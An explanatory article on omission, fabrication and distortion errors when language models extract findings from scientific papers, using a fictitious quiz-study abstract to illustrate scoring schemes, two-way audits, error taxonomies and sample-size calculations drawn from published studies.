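# Omission and fabrication when language models extract findings from scientific papers

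## What is extracted from papers and what it is used for

Scientific papers report their findings in prose, but much of the later work on those findings needs them in a table. A team pooling drug trials needs the number of patients in each arm, and a materials database needs the measured property and its unit. For a long time, people read the papers and filled in the tables by hand, which is slow. Since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do this. The models are fast and often right, but they also leave out things a paper states and sometimes supply things it does not. These errors carry over into any number later computed from the table.

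Extraction means filling a fixed set of fields, such as method and outcome, from the text of a paper. The filled set for one paper is a record. The fields depend on who wants the records. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tests models on fields that suit quantitative studies, namely population, place, sample size, variables and their units, statistical method, and effect size. *From Papers to Panoramas* (Gao, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to break each title and abstract into problem, solution, result and topic in order to map where research effort goes. The example below uses context, key idea, method, outcome and projected impact, the five fields that *MASSW* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines for a dataset of about 152,000 computer-science papers.

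### One abstract, from text to table

The following abstract is fictitious. It stands for a whole paper, so anything absent from it is absent from the paper.

> **Spaced quizzes and the forgetting of a biology lecture.** Students forget much of a lecture within weeks. We propose slowing the forgetting with short quizzes spread over the days after the lecture. We randomly assigned 120 first-year biology students to two groups of 60. One group took five quizzes over ten days; the other reread their notes for the same length of time. Two weeks after the lecture, the quiz group scored 74% on a test and the rereading group 62%. Twelve weeks after the lecture, the groups no longer differed (51% and 50%). The standard deviation was 15 percentage points in each group on both tests. Future studies should try the schedule in other first-year courses.

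Someone sends this text to a model with an instruction. The instruction first defines the fields. Context is the state of affairs before the study, and the key idea is what the paper newly proposes. Method means the test of that idea, which trips people up when the idea is itself a method: here the quiz schedule is the key idea, and the randomised comparison is the method. Outcome covers what the authors found, projected impact what they expect or recommend next. The rest of the instruction might run like this:

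> Fill each field in one or two sentences, using only the abstract. If the abstract has nothing on a field, write "N/A" and add no interpretation of your own. Return the record as JSON.

JSON is a plain-text format that pairs each field name with its content so that another program can read the result. A correct record would hold ten statements, numbered here for the scoring below.

| Field | Content of a correct record |
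|---|---|
| Context | (1) Students forget much of a lecture within weeks. |
| Key idea | (2) Short quizzes spread over the following days could slow the forgetting. |
| Method | (3) Random assignment of 120 first-year biology students to two groups of 60. (4) One group took five quizzes over ten days. (5) The other reread notes for the same length of time. |
| Outcome | (6) After two weeks the quiz group scored 74%. (7) After two weeks the rereading group scored 62%. (8) After twelve weeks the groups did not differ (51% and 50%). (9) The standard deviation was 15 points in each group. |
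| Projected impact | (10) Future studies should try the schedule in other first-year courses. |

Suppose a reviewer is collecting studies of classroom quizzes in a spreadsheet, with one row per paper. The studies use different tests, so she puts their results on a common scale by dividing the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. From the record for this paper, she calculates (74 − 62) / 15 = 0.8. She enters that figure in her spreadsheet and may never open the paper.

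Extracted records can be used in a meta-analysis, which pools the effects from many studies into one estimate. Records also serve as a benchmark's answer key. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give a model the context, key idea and method from a record and compare its predicted outcome with the outcome field. In claim-by-claim scoring, an evaluator splits a model's text into single statements and checks each one (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*). Other researchers compute counts or regressions over a whole literature. For *Bridging AI and Science*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o mini over 162,656 papers to find scientific problems to which AI methods had rarely been applied.

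A downstream evaluation is any score, estimate or ranking that someone computes from extracted records. Errors can grow between extraction and the final result. When Tan and colleagues asked models for exact statistics over a set of papers, small mistakes in the early steps often prevented a correct final answer.

### Omission, fabrication, distortion

An omission occurs when the paper states something the field asks for and the record lacks it. For example, the outcome field might read "After two weeks the quiz group scored 74% and the rereading group 62%, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group." This is accurate, but it leaves out the twelve-week result and the paper's conclusion that the benefit did not last, so the reviewer would record the study as one in which quizzes worked.

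A record is supposed to be shorter than the paper, so leaving out a detail is an omission only if the detail is "something the field asks for". Dropping the word "short" before "quizzes", for example, should not count. The distinction is partly a matter of judgement, and two careful people can disagree about it.

Fabrication is the opposite fault, in which the record states something that nothing in the paper supports. For example, the method field might be complete but end with "Graders did not know which group a student belonged to," when the abstract doesn't mention graders. The sentence is easy to believe because many real trials do grade this way, and a reviewer rating the study's quality would credit it with a precaution the paper never reported.

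In a distortion, the record states something the paper contains, but with the wrong value, scope, group or time point. Suppose the record gives the two-week scores as 74% and 50%. The abstract does contain 50%, but as the rereading group's score after twelve weeks. This error widens the gap between the groups from 12 points to 24 and doubles the reviewer's effect size from 0.8 to 1.6. A score of 52%, which appears nowhere in the abstract, would also be a distortion, because the paper reports a different two-week score for that group.

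Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, classified models' mistakes on sepsis trials in nearly the same way. Their categories are missing data, incorrect data (the wrong population, outcome, time point, treatment group or analysis set), fabricated data and other errors.

Much of the literature uses the looser term hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) apply it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document (roughly, distortion) and extrinsic if it adds material from outside (roughly, fabrication). Other studies use the word only for fabrication, so two published "hallucination rates" may count different things. Neither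 usage covers omission, so dropping the twelve-week result from every record would not raise a model's hallucination rate.

### Precision and recall

Counting these errors takes a reference standard, the human-checked record against which an extraction is judged. The ten statements in the table above can serve as one. Precision is the share of what the model extracted that is right, and recall is the share of what it should have extracted that it got right:

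precision = correct / (correct + distorted + fabricated)

recall = correct / (correct + distorted + omitted)

The scheme is much older than language models. Chinchor and Sundheim's *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, written for a 1993 evaluation of extraction programs, classifies each slot as correct, partial, incorrect, spurious, missing, or blank in both the program's output and the answer key. It computes the same two ratios, with half credit for partial matches. *OpenExtract* (2026), a pipeline for health reviews, applies the ratios to data points from papers, using the more common terms true positives, false positives and false negatives.

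Each of the three faulty records contains one error. They score as follows.

| Record | Correct | Distorted | Fabricated | Omitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the twelve-week result | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9/9 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Adds the unaware graders | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10/11 = 91% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Gives 50% for 62% | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9/10 = 90% | 9/10 = 90% |

An omission lowers only recall, a fabrication lowers only precision, and a distortion lowers both because a wrong value replaces the right one. Different errors can still give the same precision and recall. A record with one omission and one fabrication has nine correct statements out of ten extracted and ten expected, so it scores 90% on both measures, the same as the record with the distorted score. Chinchor and Sundheim dealt with this by reporting separate rates for missing, spurious and substituted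 answers.

The ratios also don't measure importance, and the record with perfect precision is arguably the most misleading of the three. Omitting the twelve-week result lowers recall by ten points, as much as omitting the remark that students forget lectures would.

### Faithful to the paper, or true of the world

A true statement is still a fabrication if the paper doesn't support it. For example, a record of the quiz paper might add that psychologists call the benefit of such quizzes the testing effect. This is true, but the abstract never uses the term, so the statement is a fabrication.

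Researchers usually call the first property faithfulness and the second factuality, although usage varies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers measure factuality against world knowledge and others against the source text, in which case it means the same as faithfulness. *FaithBench* (2024) gives an example where the two differ. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is correct but unfaithful to the passage.

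Valjakka and colleagues define the difference formally. Let R be the reference text and c a single claim in the model's output. An output fails the faithfulness test if it contains any claim that R does not support (R ⊭ c). It fails the factual-correctness test only if R contradicts a claim (R ⊨ ¬c), or if a claim is specific enough to check and false. The testing-effect sentence fails the first test and passes the second. The sentence about graders also fails the first, but whether it passes the second depends on how those tests were marked, which a reader can't know from the abstract.

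The appropriate test depends on the task. Valjakka and colleagues object to penalizing a correct answer for a true extra detail in open-ended question answering, but they accept faithfulness as the usual target when a model works from a given text. Even then, there is a reasonable argument for allowing true additions. Maynez and colleagues would accept background knowledge in a summary if it was correct and improved the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news summary that expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contained neither the title nor the first name, but both were correct and would help a reader.

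The lenient view is hard to defend for extraction, because the reviewer wants to know what this study found. If a model has learned from fifty other papers on quizzes and fills a gap in the record with what such papers generally report, the statement may well be true, but the reviewer will count it as evidence from a fifty-first study. Strictness also has a drawback, since a faithful record of a mistaken paper repeats the mistake.

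Unsupported additions are often false or impossible to confirm. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in BBC article summaries generated by BART, a model that predates ChatGPT. They found 441 that were absent from the source but true, and 421 that were absent and either false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues tested still older systems on the same collection of articles and found that more than 90% of the additions absent from the source were wrong.

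### Why a missing finding goes unnoticed

In the record that lacks the twelve-week result, all five fields have content, the numbers are right, and no field contradicts another. If the reviewer checks the record against the paper line by line, all nine statements pass. To find the missing tenth, she would have to read the paper for anything the record leaves out, which amounts to doing the extraction again. With the invented sentence about graders, she at least has a claim to search for in the paper.

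Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that "an omitted fact leaves no output span to verify." People who have the source can still find omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a count in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts.

Software is worse at catching omissions, even when it has the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted single errors in clinical notes and had a second model, the judge, score each note against the consultation transcript. They measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the same note without the error, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The weakness may be specific to machines, since physicians in an earlier study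 they cite caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

An empty field is the closest thing to a warning in a record, but it is ambiguous. "N/A" under projected impact may mean that the paper makes no recommendation or that the model missed one. Chinchor and Sundheim were already concerned about whether a program leaves a slot blank because it has determined that nothing belongs there or because it lacks the knowledge to fill it. They excluded correctly blank slots from the score so that programs that extracted very little would not benefit from them.

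*Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (Sharma, 2026) measured the problem on physics papers with a small open model. When the model reported that a paper gave some setting of the calculation, it was right 95.7% of the time. When it marked a setting as absent, it was right at most 47% of the time, so in more than half of those cases the paper gave the setting and the model missed it. A larger model would presumably miss fewer settings, but its wrong blanks would still look the same as its correct ones. Wrong blanks can also change a result. Xie and colleagues count a paper as applying AI to science only if the fields for problem, method and usage all have content, so one wrongly empty field removes the paper from the count. The missing twelve-week result does not even leave a blank, because the outcome field already contains two correct scores.

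## Checking an extraction by hand

A record can look complete even when a finding is missing, so the only way to learn how often a model omits findings is to reopen some of the papers. Reopening all of them would defeat the purpose of the extraction, but a random sample is enough if the checker does two things. The first is to look for each of the paper's findings in the record, which catches omissions. The second is to look for each of the record's findings in the paper, which catches fabrications.

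### The two-way audit

Suppose the reviewer now has a model's records for 400 papers on classroom quizzes. She could audit them as follows.

1. Write down the rules, including which text counts as the paper (abstract, full text, supplement) and what each field asks for. The pathologists who checked *Ovarian Stainology*, a database of tumour stains, settled some of this only as they went. They decided, for example, that exact duplicates and data on non-ovarian tumours were not errors.
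2. Draw papers at random from the records that will actually be used. A fresh run of the model may give different ones: Oami and colleagues found that only 44.8% of ChatGPT-4o's outcome entries agreed across three sessions. Leave out papers that helped to tune the instruction. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, kept three such papers among their 24 and acknowledged a possible bias.
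3. List each paper's findings with the record closed. For the quiz paper, the list would hold the ten statements of a correct record.
4. Look for each listed finding in the record, and mark the absent ones as omissions.
5. Trace every statement in the record back to a passage in the paper, checking the group, time point and unit as well as the value. Mark each statement that fails as a fabrication or a distortion.
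6. Repair the list. If tracing turns up a statement that the paper supports and the list lacks, the reviewer overlooked it herself, and the statement counts as correct.

She makes the list before opening the record so that the record doesn't steer her reading. Someone who has just seen two correct two-week scores will look for them in the paper, find them and move on. For the same reason, the experts in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) wrote their answers without seeing the models'. The study covered 24 papers on a virus suspected of causing breast cancer.

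Checking in only one direction misses one kind of error. If the reviewer only traces statements back to the paper, she will pass the record that omits the twelve-week result. If she only works from her list, she will pass the record with the invented sentence about graders, because she will find all ten findings and have no reason to look at the eleventh statement. Either check would catch the misplaced 50%.

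Tracing extracted findings back to the paper is quick, but it doesn't reveal omissions, even when the model supplies its sources. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) reports that people took 36 minutes to extract a study from scratch and 13 minutes to review the model's version. Checking is faster still when the model supplies its sources. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a pipeline for old reports at the drug companies Bayer and Roche returned each value with the verbatim passage, page number and section. Curators spent less time searching, and they could tell whether the model had read the wrong section or misread the right one.

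Checkers also have to trace each statement separately, because people who read for a general impression miss fabricated details even in their own field. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to criticise a small open model's answers about the scientists' own papers. Without a checklist, only one noticed invented citation details, because the model had got that scientist's name wrong. With a checklist of error types, eight noticed such details according to the study's table, although its text names only five.

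The sample should cover difficult fields as well as easy ones. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, objected to a published accuracy of 100% because the test lacked difficult fields. The model had read the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled fields such as theme, time and place, which a reader could fill from the abstract. None required an effect estimate or a denominator. A reviewer who needs effect sizes learns little from such a score, so she should report error rates separately for each field.

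### One record under three schemes

After finding the errors, the reviewer has to label them, and published studies use different labels. Oami and colleagues grade each error in their four categories as major or minor. They mark a background field, such as the eligibility criteria, as "no error" if about 80% of its content is right, so a field with a small omission can still be marked "no error". They are stricter with outcome data, where any wrong number that could change a meta-analysis is a major error.

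Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, use three labels: correct, missing and hallucinated. They divide "hallucinated" into incorrect values, incorrect units and overgeneralised statements (those that are too vague or lack necessary detail). They have no separate subtype for content the model invented entirely.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* puts fabrications and distortions in one class and omissions in another. It also includes a useful class that most schemes lack, the paper-supported addition, for things the model found in the paper that the experts did not mention.

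Suppose a model's record of the quiz paper contains ten statements. Seven are correct, three contain errors, and the twelve-week result is missing. The table shows how each scheme would label these faults, treating every statement as a separate field.

| Fault in the record | Oami and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "120 students", without "first-year biology" | Missing, or no error if about 80% of the content survives | Hallucinated (overgeneralised) | Omission |
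| Rereading group scored 50% after two weeks | Incorrect | Hallucinated (incorrect value) | Hallucination or distortion |
| Graders did not know the groups | Fabricated | Hallucinated | Hallucination or distortion |
| No twelve-week result | Missing | Missing | Omission |
| "Hallucinated" share of the ten statements | 1/10 = 10% | 3/10 = 30% | 2/10 = 20% |

Every column covers the same record, but the hallucination rate is three times as high under the widest definition as under the narrowest. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, even a lost detail can count as a hallucination.

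Error rates from real data vary just as much with how they are calculated. In one session, Oami and colleagues checked 504 background entries from ChatGPT-4o and found 46 missing, 21 incorrect, 2 fabricated and 10 with other errors. Fabrications alone make up 0.4% of the entries (2 of 504), while fabrications and incorrect values together make up 4.6% (23 of 504). Some studies report shares of all errors instead, which would change these figures to 2.5% and 29% (2 and 23 of 79). Readers of a published hallucination rate therefore need to know both which errors it counts and what the researchers divided by.

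Other schemes give omissions the same middle grade as other errors. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic studies, the checker graded entries as correct, partially correct or incorrect. An entry was partially correct if it left out one of a study's graft types or was otherwise incomplete or imprecise, so an omission rate can't be calculated from the grades. This problem was avoidable. In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of errors by human extractors, Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) had already separated wrong values, incomplete or badly selected data, and misinterpretation.

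Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme, with 20 error patterns in seven categories, and a checker can assign several patterns to one answer. They assess correctness and completeness separately. They also distinguish an answer that misses the main point from one that only lacks details. This distinction would separate omitting the twelve-week result from omitting "first-year biology". The other schemes can do this only through a severity grade, if they have one.

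Twenty codes are probably too many for a reviewer with 400 records. She can keep most of the information by labelling each statement as correct, omitted, distorted or fabricated and marking severity separately. She can merge distortions and fabrications later to compare her rate with someone else's, but splitting a merged count would mean redoing the audit.

The severity mark should reflect how the records will be used. Simmons and colleagues asked whether a human reviewer might reasonably make each error without misleading anyone. By that standard they accepted 68% of 173 entries, although only 42% were fully accurate. They defined "hallucination" narrowly and applied the label to only two entries, but their "major error" label includes reporting interventions that a study never evaluated, which some readers would also call hallucinations.

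### Hard cases

A checker can settle many doubtful cases by asking whether someone who relied on the record would believe something the paper does not support. If so, the error is a fabrication. If they would only know less than someone who had read the paper, it is an omission.

Dropping the hedge from "quizzes may slow forgetting" is a distortion, because the reader comes away with a firmer claim than the researchers made. The same test, whether the reader is misled, separates two examples that Li and colleagues both label overgeneralised. Writing "randomized" where the paper describes a 1:1 computer-generated list is an omission, because the word is vague but true. Dropping "living independently" from a trial's inclusion criteria is a distortion, because the reader will think the trial was open to people it excluded.

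A correct inference that the paper does not state is harder to classify. The quiz paper never mentions a gap of 12 points, but 74 minus 62 is 12, so it would be unreasonable to call that figure a fabrication. Simmons and colleagues label such entries "not stated in article" and accept them if the inference is right. Their example is a study that a human reviewer had classified as ecological (comparing groups or areas instead of individuals), although the article did not use the word. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, were stricter. When GPT-5.2 inferred a symptom from a patient's medication, they counted it as an error, though one distinct from hallucination.

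A workable rule is to accept an inference if it follows from the paper's text and the field's definition, and to reject it if it requires guessing what happened in the study. Under this rule, the 12-point gap is acceptable, but "Graders were probably unaware of the groups, since the trial was randomised" is not. Accepted inferences should be marked separately, because a model can make arithmetic errors and may have been told to add no interpretation.

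A correct number in the wrong row, such as the misplaced 50%, is a distortion. It is easy to miss because a search of the paper for "50%" finds a match. Tan and colleagues guard against this by asking for linked items together, such as each study population with its own sample size. Models can miss these errors too. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped rows and columns in a human-made extraction and asked a model to check the result. The model passed all 40 wrong cells and cited page numbers for them. The reviewer should count each wrong cell, since each could enter a calculation, but she should note that one slip caused them all.

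Material taken from the wrong part of a paper also belongs here. Simmons and colleagues saw their model take a manuscript's submission or acceptance date from the paper and give it as the study period.

Sometimes a model correctly answers a question other than the one asked. One of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' experts asked how a type of lens-like optical element is made and got a description of its properties. The expert found most of the description true. In an extraction record, this would be an omission in the field for manufacturing method, and the supported statements about properties would be misplaced but not fabricated.

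A guess that happens to be true is still a fabrication, like the remark about the testing effect. Even if the trial's public registration confirmed that the graders didn't know the group assignments, the sentence saying so would pass only if the audit's rules count the registration as part of the paper. If an audit credited lucky guesses, its results would depend partly on how typical the sampled studies were, because guesses are more often right about typical studies.

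*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that the model was more likely to give false data when a paper lacked the requested information. An auditor should therefore keep the fields for which a paper has no information and report them separately. Suppose a model invents entries in 4 of 100 fields, and all four are among the 20 fields for which the papers had no information. Its fabrication rate is 4% overall, but 20% on the fields where the right answer was "N/A".

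Rules reduce disagreement but don't remove it. In Oami and colleagues' study, the two reviewers agreed only 75.8% of the time on whether an outcome entry from ChatGPT-4o contained an error. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) used adjudicators who did not know how each extraction had been made, but still concluded in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* that classifying errors "required subjective judgment". Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, and their rate of agreement should be reported with the error rate.

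### When the human missed it

So far, the reviewer's list has served as the ground truth. But she can overlook findings too, and her mistakes bias the model's score in a predictable direction.

A gap in the reference standard can make a correct statement look like a fabrication or hide a real omission. Suppose she forgets to list the standard deviation and the model returns all ten correct statements. Her list has only nine items, so the standard deviation counts as a fabrication and the record's precision falls to 9/10. If she and the model instead both miss the twelve-week result, the record matches her list exactly and scores 100% on both precision and recall.

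The first effect can be large when the questions are open-ended. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts*, 62 of GPT-5's 75 long answers contained something that was absent from the combined answers of three experts. The researchers checked the papers and found support for the additions in all 62. Someone who compared the answers only with the experts' text could have reported hallucinations in 83% of them, when there were none. The study's omission count may overstate how much relevant material GPT-5 left out. Of the 75 answers, 67 lacked something that at least one expert had written, but some of the experts' material was irrelevant to the question.

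Human reference standards can contain many errors even when the categories are fixed. Hier and colleagues had two people mark 17 groups of symptoms as present or absent in 100 neurology notes, and one of the two then settled their disagreements. GPT-5.2 marked 83 symptoms as present that this reference standard had as absent. When the researchers reread the notes, they judged that the model was probably right about 45 of the 83. These were clinical notes, which are messier than papers. Other studies of patient records also found errors in the human reference. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, models and people scored patients' other illnesses. In about a third of the records where they disagreed, the model had correctly identified conditions that the human consensus got wrong. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from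 Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) traces several apparent model errors to omissions and wrong labels in the reference.

The effect seems smaller with published papers and well-defined fields. Sercombe and colleagues found that the model was right and the human wrong in 14 fields (3.25%) of one review and 4 (1.16%) of another. But an error of one to three percentage points could still obscure a fabrication rate of around one per cent.

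Careful evaluators can still assign faulty labels. For *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained evaluators worked independently and an expert resolved their disagreements. Even so, the team corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels it audited, mostly because the evaluators had understood the definition differently. Written rules might have prevented this, though more careful reading would not have.

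Checkers can agree closely even when the reference is wrong. Li and colleagues had a model compare each extracted value with the reference value, without access to the paper. Two people repeated the comparison for 900 fields and agreed with the model 96% of the time. They also judged entries against the reference, so a finding missing from it would have led to the same errors in all three sets of judgments.

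The remedy is to reopen the paper wherever the model and the reference disagree, and to correct the reference if it is wrong, as Oami and colleagues did. But checking only the disagreements biases the results in the model's favor, because each correction turns an apparent model error into a correct answer, while mistakes that the model and the human share stay hidden. The reviewer should therefore also reopen a few randomly chosen papers on which the two agree.

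Discarding disputed items is a worse solution. The reference standard in *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026) records whether an abstract names a relevant cohort, a group of people followed over time. Judging by the published figures, one rater marked 45 of the 199 abstracts as positive and the other marked 30, with 26 in common. The researchers dropped the 23 abstracts on which the raters disagreed. Those were presumably the hardest, so the model's scores on the remaining 176 probably overstate its performance.

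### How large a sample

Suppose the reviewer audits 20 papers with ten expected statements each and finds that the model omitted 24 of the 200. The omission rate in her sample is 12%. For an observed rate p in n independent statements, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives 12% ± 4.5 points, or roughly 7.5% to 16.5%.

This formula is rough when errors are few, and it fails when there are none, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Fabrications are often rare enough for this to happen. If the true fabrication rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent fields is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

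(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the reviewer finds no fabrications in 100 fields, the true rate could therefore still be about 3%. That would mean 120 invented statements across her 400 records of ten statements each. She would need 300 fields with no fabrications to lower the limit to 1%.

The 3/n rule shows that some perfect scores are less conclusive than they look. The model in *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.769 against 26 positive abstracts, which means it made 20 correct detections and no false ones. The rule puts the upper limit on the share of detections that are false at 3/20, or 15%, and solving the equation exactly gives 14%. The true precision could therefore be as low as 86%.

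Both calculations assume that the fields are independent, but fields from the same paper are not. A bad scan of a table can corrupt every number in it, and a model that confuses two groups once may repeat the error throughout the record. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts*, GPT-5 Nano gave seven faulty answers, but they came from only four separate mistakes because it repeated itself across questions about the same papers.

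Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of statements checked per paper and ρ measures how strongly errors within a paper are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (a paper's statements are all right or all wrong). With ten statements per paper and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The reviewer's 200 statements then give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and her interval widens from ±4.5 to ±7.5 points. If she had checked two statements from each of 100 papers instead, the interval would be about ±5 points.

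GPT-5's result in the same study, zero hallucinations in 75 answers, needs similar caution. It suggests an upper limit of 4% on the hallucination rate, but the answers concern only 24 papers. If errors within a paper always occurred together, the sample would amount to 24 observations and the limit would be about 12%. The appropriate limit is presumably between these two figures.

Hier and colleagues avoid guessing ρ by resampling their notes. They draw 100 notes at random from their 100, with repeats allowed, keep all 17 decisions for each note together, and recalculate the scores. They do this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The reviewer can do the same with papers, but if her sample contains no fabrications, the redrawn samples won't either.

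In that case she can count records instead of fields. If she traces every statement in 100 randomly chosen records and finds no fabrication, at most about 3% of all her records contain one, no matter how errors cluster within a paper. Tracing them would take about 22 hours at Sercombe and colleagues' 13 minutes per paper. Listing the findings of all 100 papers, at 36 minutes each, would take another 60 hours. She could reasonably trace all 100 records but list the findings of only 30 of the papers, chosen at random, which would take 18 hours. She would then have to accept a wider interval for omissions than for fabrications.

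## How often models omit and fabricate

In most published studies, models left out more findings than they invented. The omission rate varies widely. In one study of sepsis trials, between 2.6% and 65% of the cells lacked data that the papers contained, depending on the model and the kind of data.

### Sepsis trials, cell by cell

Oami and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 36 studies behind five questions in Japan's sepsis guidelines, such as whether patients do better with less intravenous fluid. In May and June 2024, they uploaded each PDF through the models' public web interfaces and asked for 14 background items per study, including the design, eligibility criteria and treatments, and for outcomes such as deaths. Each session produced 504 background cells and 208 outcome cells, which two reviewers compared with a human extraction.

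The table below gives the first session's errors as shares of all cells, where the article gives shares of all errors.

| Data and model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, ChatGPT-4o | 46 (9.1%) | 21 (4.2%) | 2 (0.4%) | 10 (2.0%) |
| Background, Claude 3 Sonnet | 15 (3.0%) | 17 (3.4%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Background, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 (2.6%) | 26 (5.2%) | 11 (2.2%) | 2 (0.4%) |
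| Outcomes, ChatGPT-4o | 62 (29.8%) | 11 (5.3%) | 2 (1.0%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Outcomes, Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 (12.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 2 (1.0%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Outcomes, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 (65.4%) | 5 (2.4%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |

ChatGPT-4o missed about three in ten outcome cells and fabricated one in a hundred. It fabricated outcomes at more than twice the rate of background items, but each group had two fabricated cells, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

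For all three models, outcome errors were mostly missing data, but background errors were not. In the background cells, Claude 3 Sonnet had slightly more wrong values than missing ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had twice as many. This is partly because background cells were graded leniently, so small omissions did not count as errors.

Gemini 1.5 Pro left 136 outcome cells missing. When the researchers followed the same request with an instruction to look for problems in the answer and improve it, the count fell to 73, so not all of the omissions reflected an inability to find the data. The same follow-up raised ChatGPT-4o's count from 62 to 77.

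Exposure to the papers in training doesn't seem to explain the models' results. Oami and colleagues compared open-access papers with paywalled ones, which are less likely to be in the training data. For outcomes, ChatGPT-4o got 60.5% of cells right in the open-access papers and 67.2% in the paywalled ones. Claude 3 Sonnet also did slightly better on the paywalled papers.

### Missing, or never requested

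Li and colleagues found an even stronger imbalance, with missing fields making up about 88% of the errors and wrong values 10%. In April 2025, they ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 on the full papers for the 58 trials behind six published meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. They tried four extraction methods and pooled the errors, which comprised 19,470 missing fields, 2,296 wrong values, 267 statements that were too general and 163 wrong units.

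The recall figures, unlike these shares, show how often a field went missing. Recall for statistical results ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 across models and methods, and recall for study information, such as the population and eligibility criteria, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

Some fields were missing because the request for them was unclear. The generic instruction called for relevant characteristics and outcomes without naming any, while the reference standard contained only the measurements that each meta-analysis had used. For example, one meta-analysis covers the effect of a group of diabetes drugs on bone, and a trial on that subject might report dozens of results. If a model returned most of them but skipped osteocalcin, a marker of bone formation that the meta-analysis needed, the field counted as missing, even though a human reader given the same instruction might have skipped it too.

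When Li and colleagues named the outcomes in the instruction, recall rose by about 15 points on average. That is a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall came from the vague request, though naming an outcome also makes it easier to find. Even with the outcomes named, recall for statistical results reached only about 0.76, so roughly a quarter of the expected values were still missing or wrong.

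Overlooking one result can also leave several fields missing, such as two average scores and a standard deviation, so the 19,470 missing fields may come from far fewer overlooked results.

The scoring was also better suited to finding omissions than fabrications. The scoring model only compared pairs of extracted and reference values, and an invented statement usually has no reference value to pair with, so it presumably missed many fabrications.

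Oami and colleagues asked three models for a predefined set of items and had people look for fabricated data. In the first session, missing data accounted for 298 of the 415 errors across all three models (72%). Omissions therefore do outnumber fabrications, but by how much depends on how clearly the instruction specifies what to extract.

### Papers checked by their own authors

In *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI papers to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it for the hypotheses, the experiments and the interpretation of the results. Each paper's first author then rated and corrected the output, since the people who wrote a paper are best placed to notice a missing hypothesis.

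In 75% of the studies, the output covered every hypothesis and experiment at least partly. When the model missed hypotheses in a paper, it always found others, identifying seven of nine in one paper and one of two in another. For two papers, the output omitted an entire experiment.

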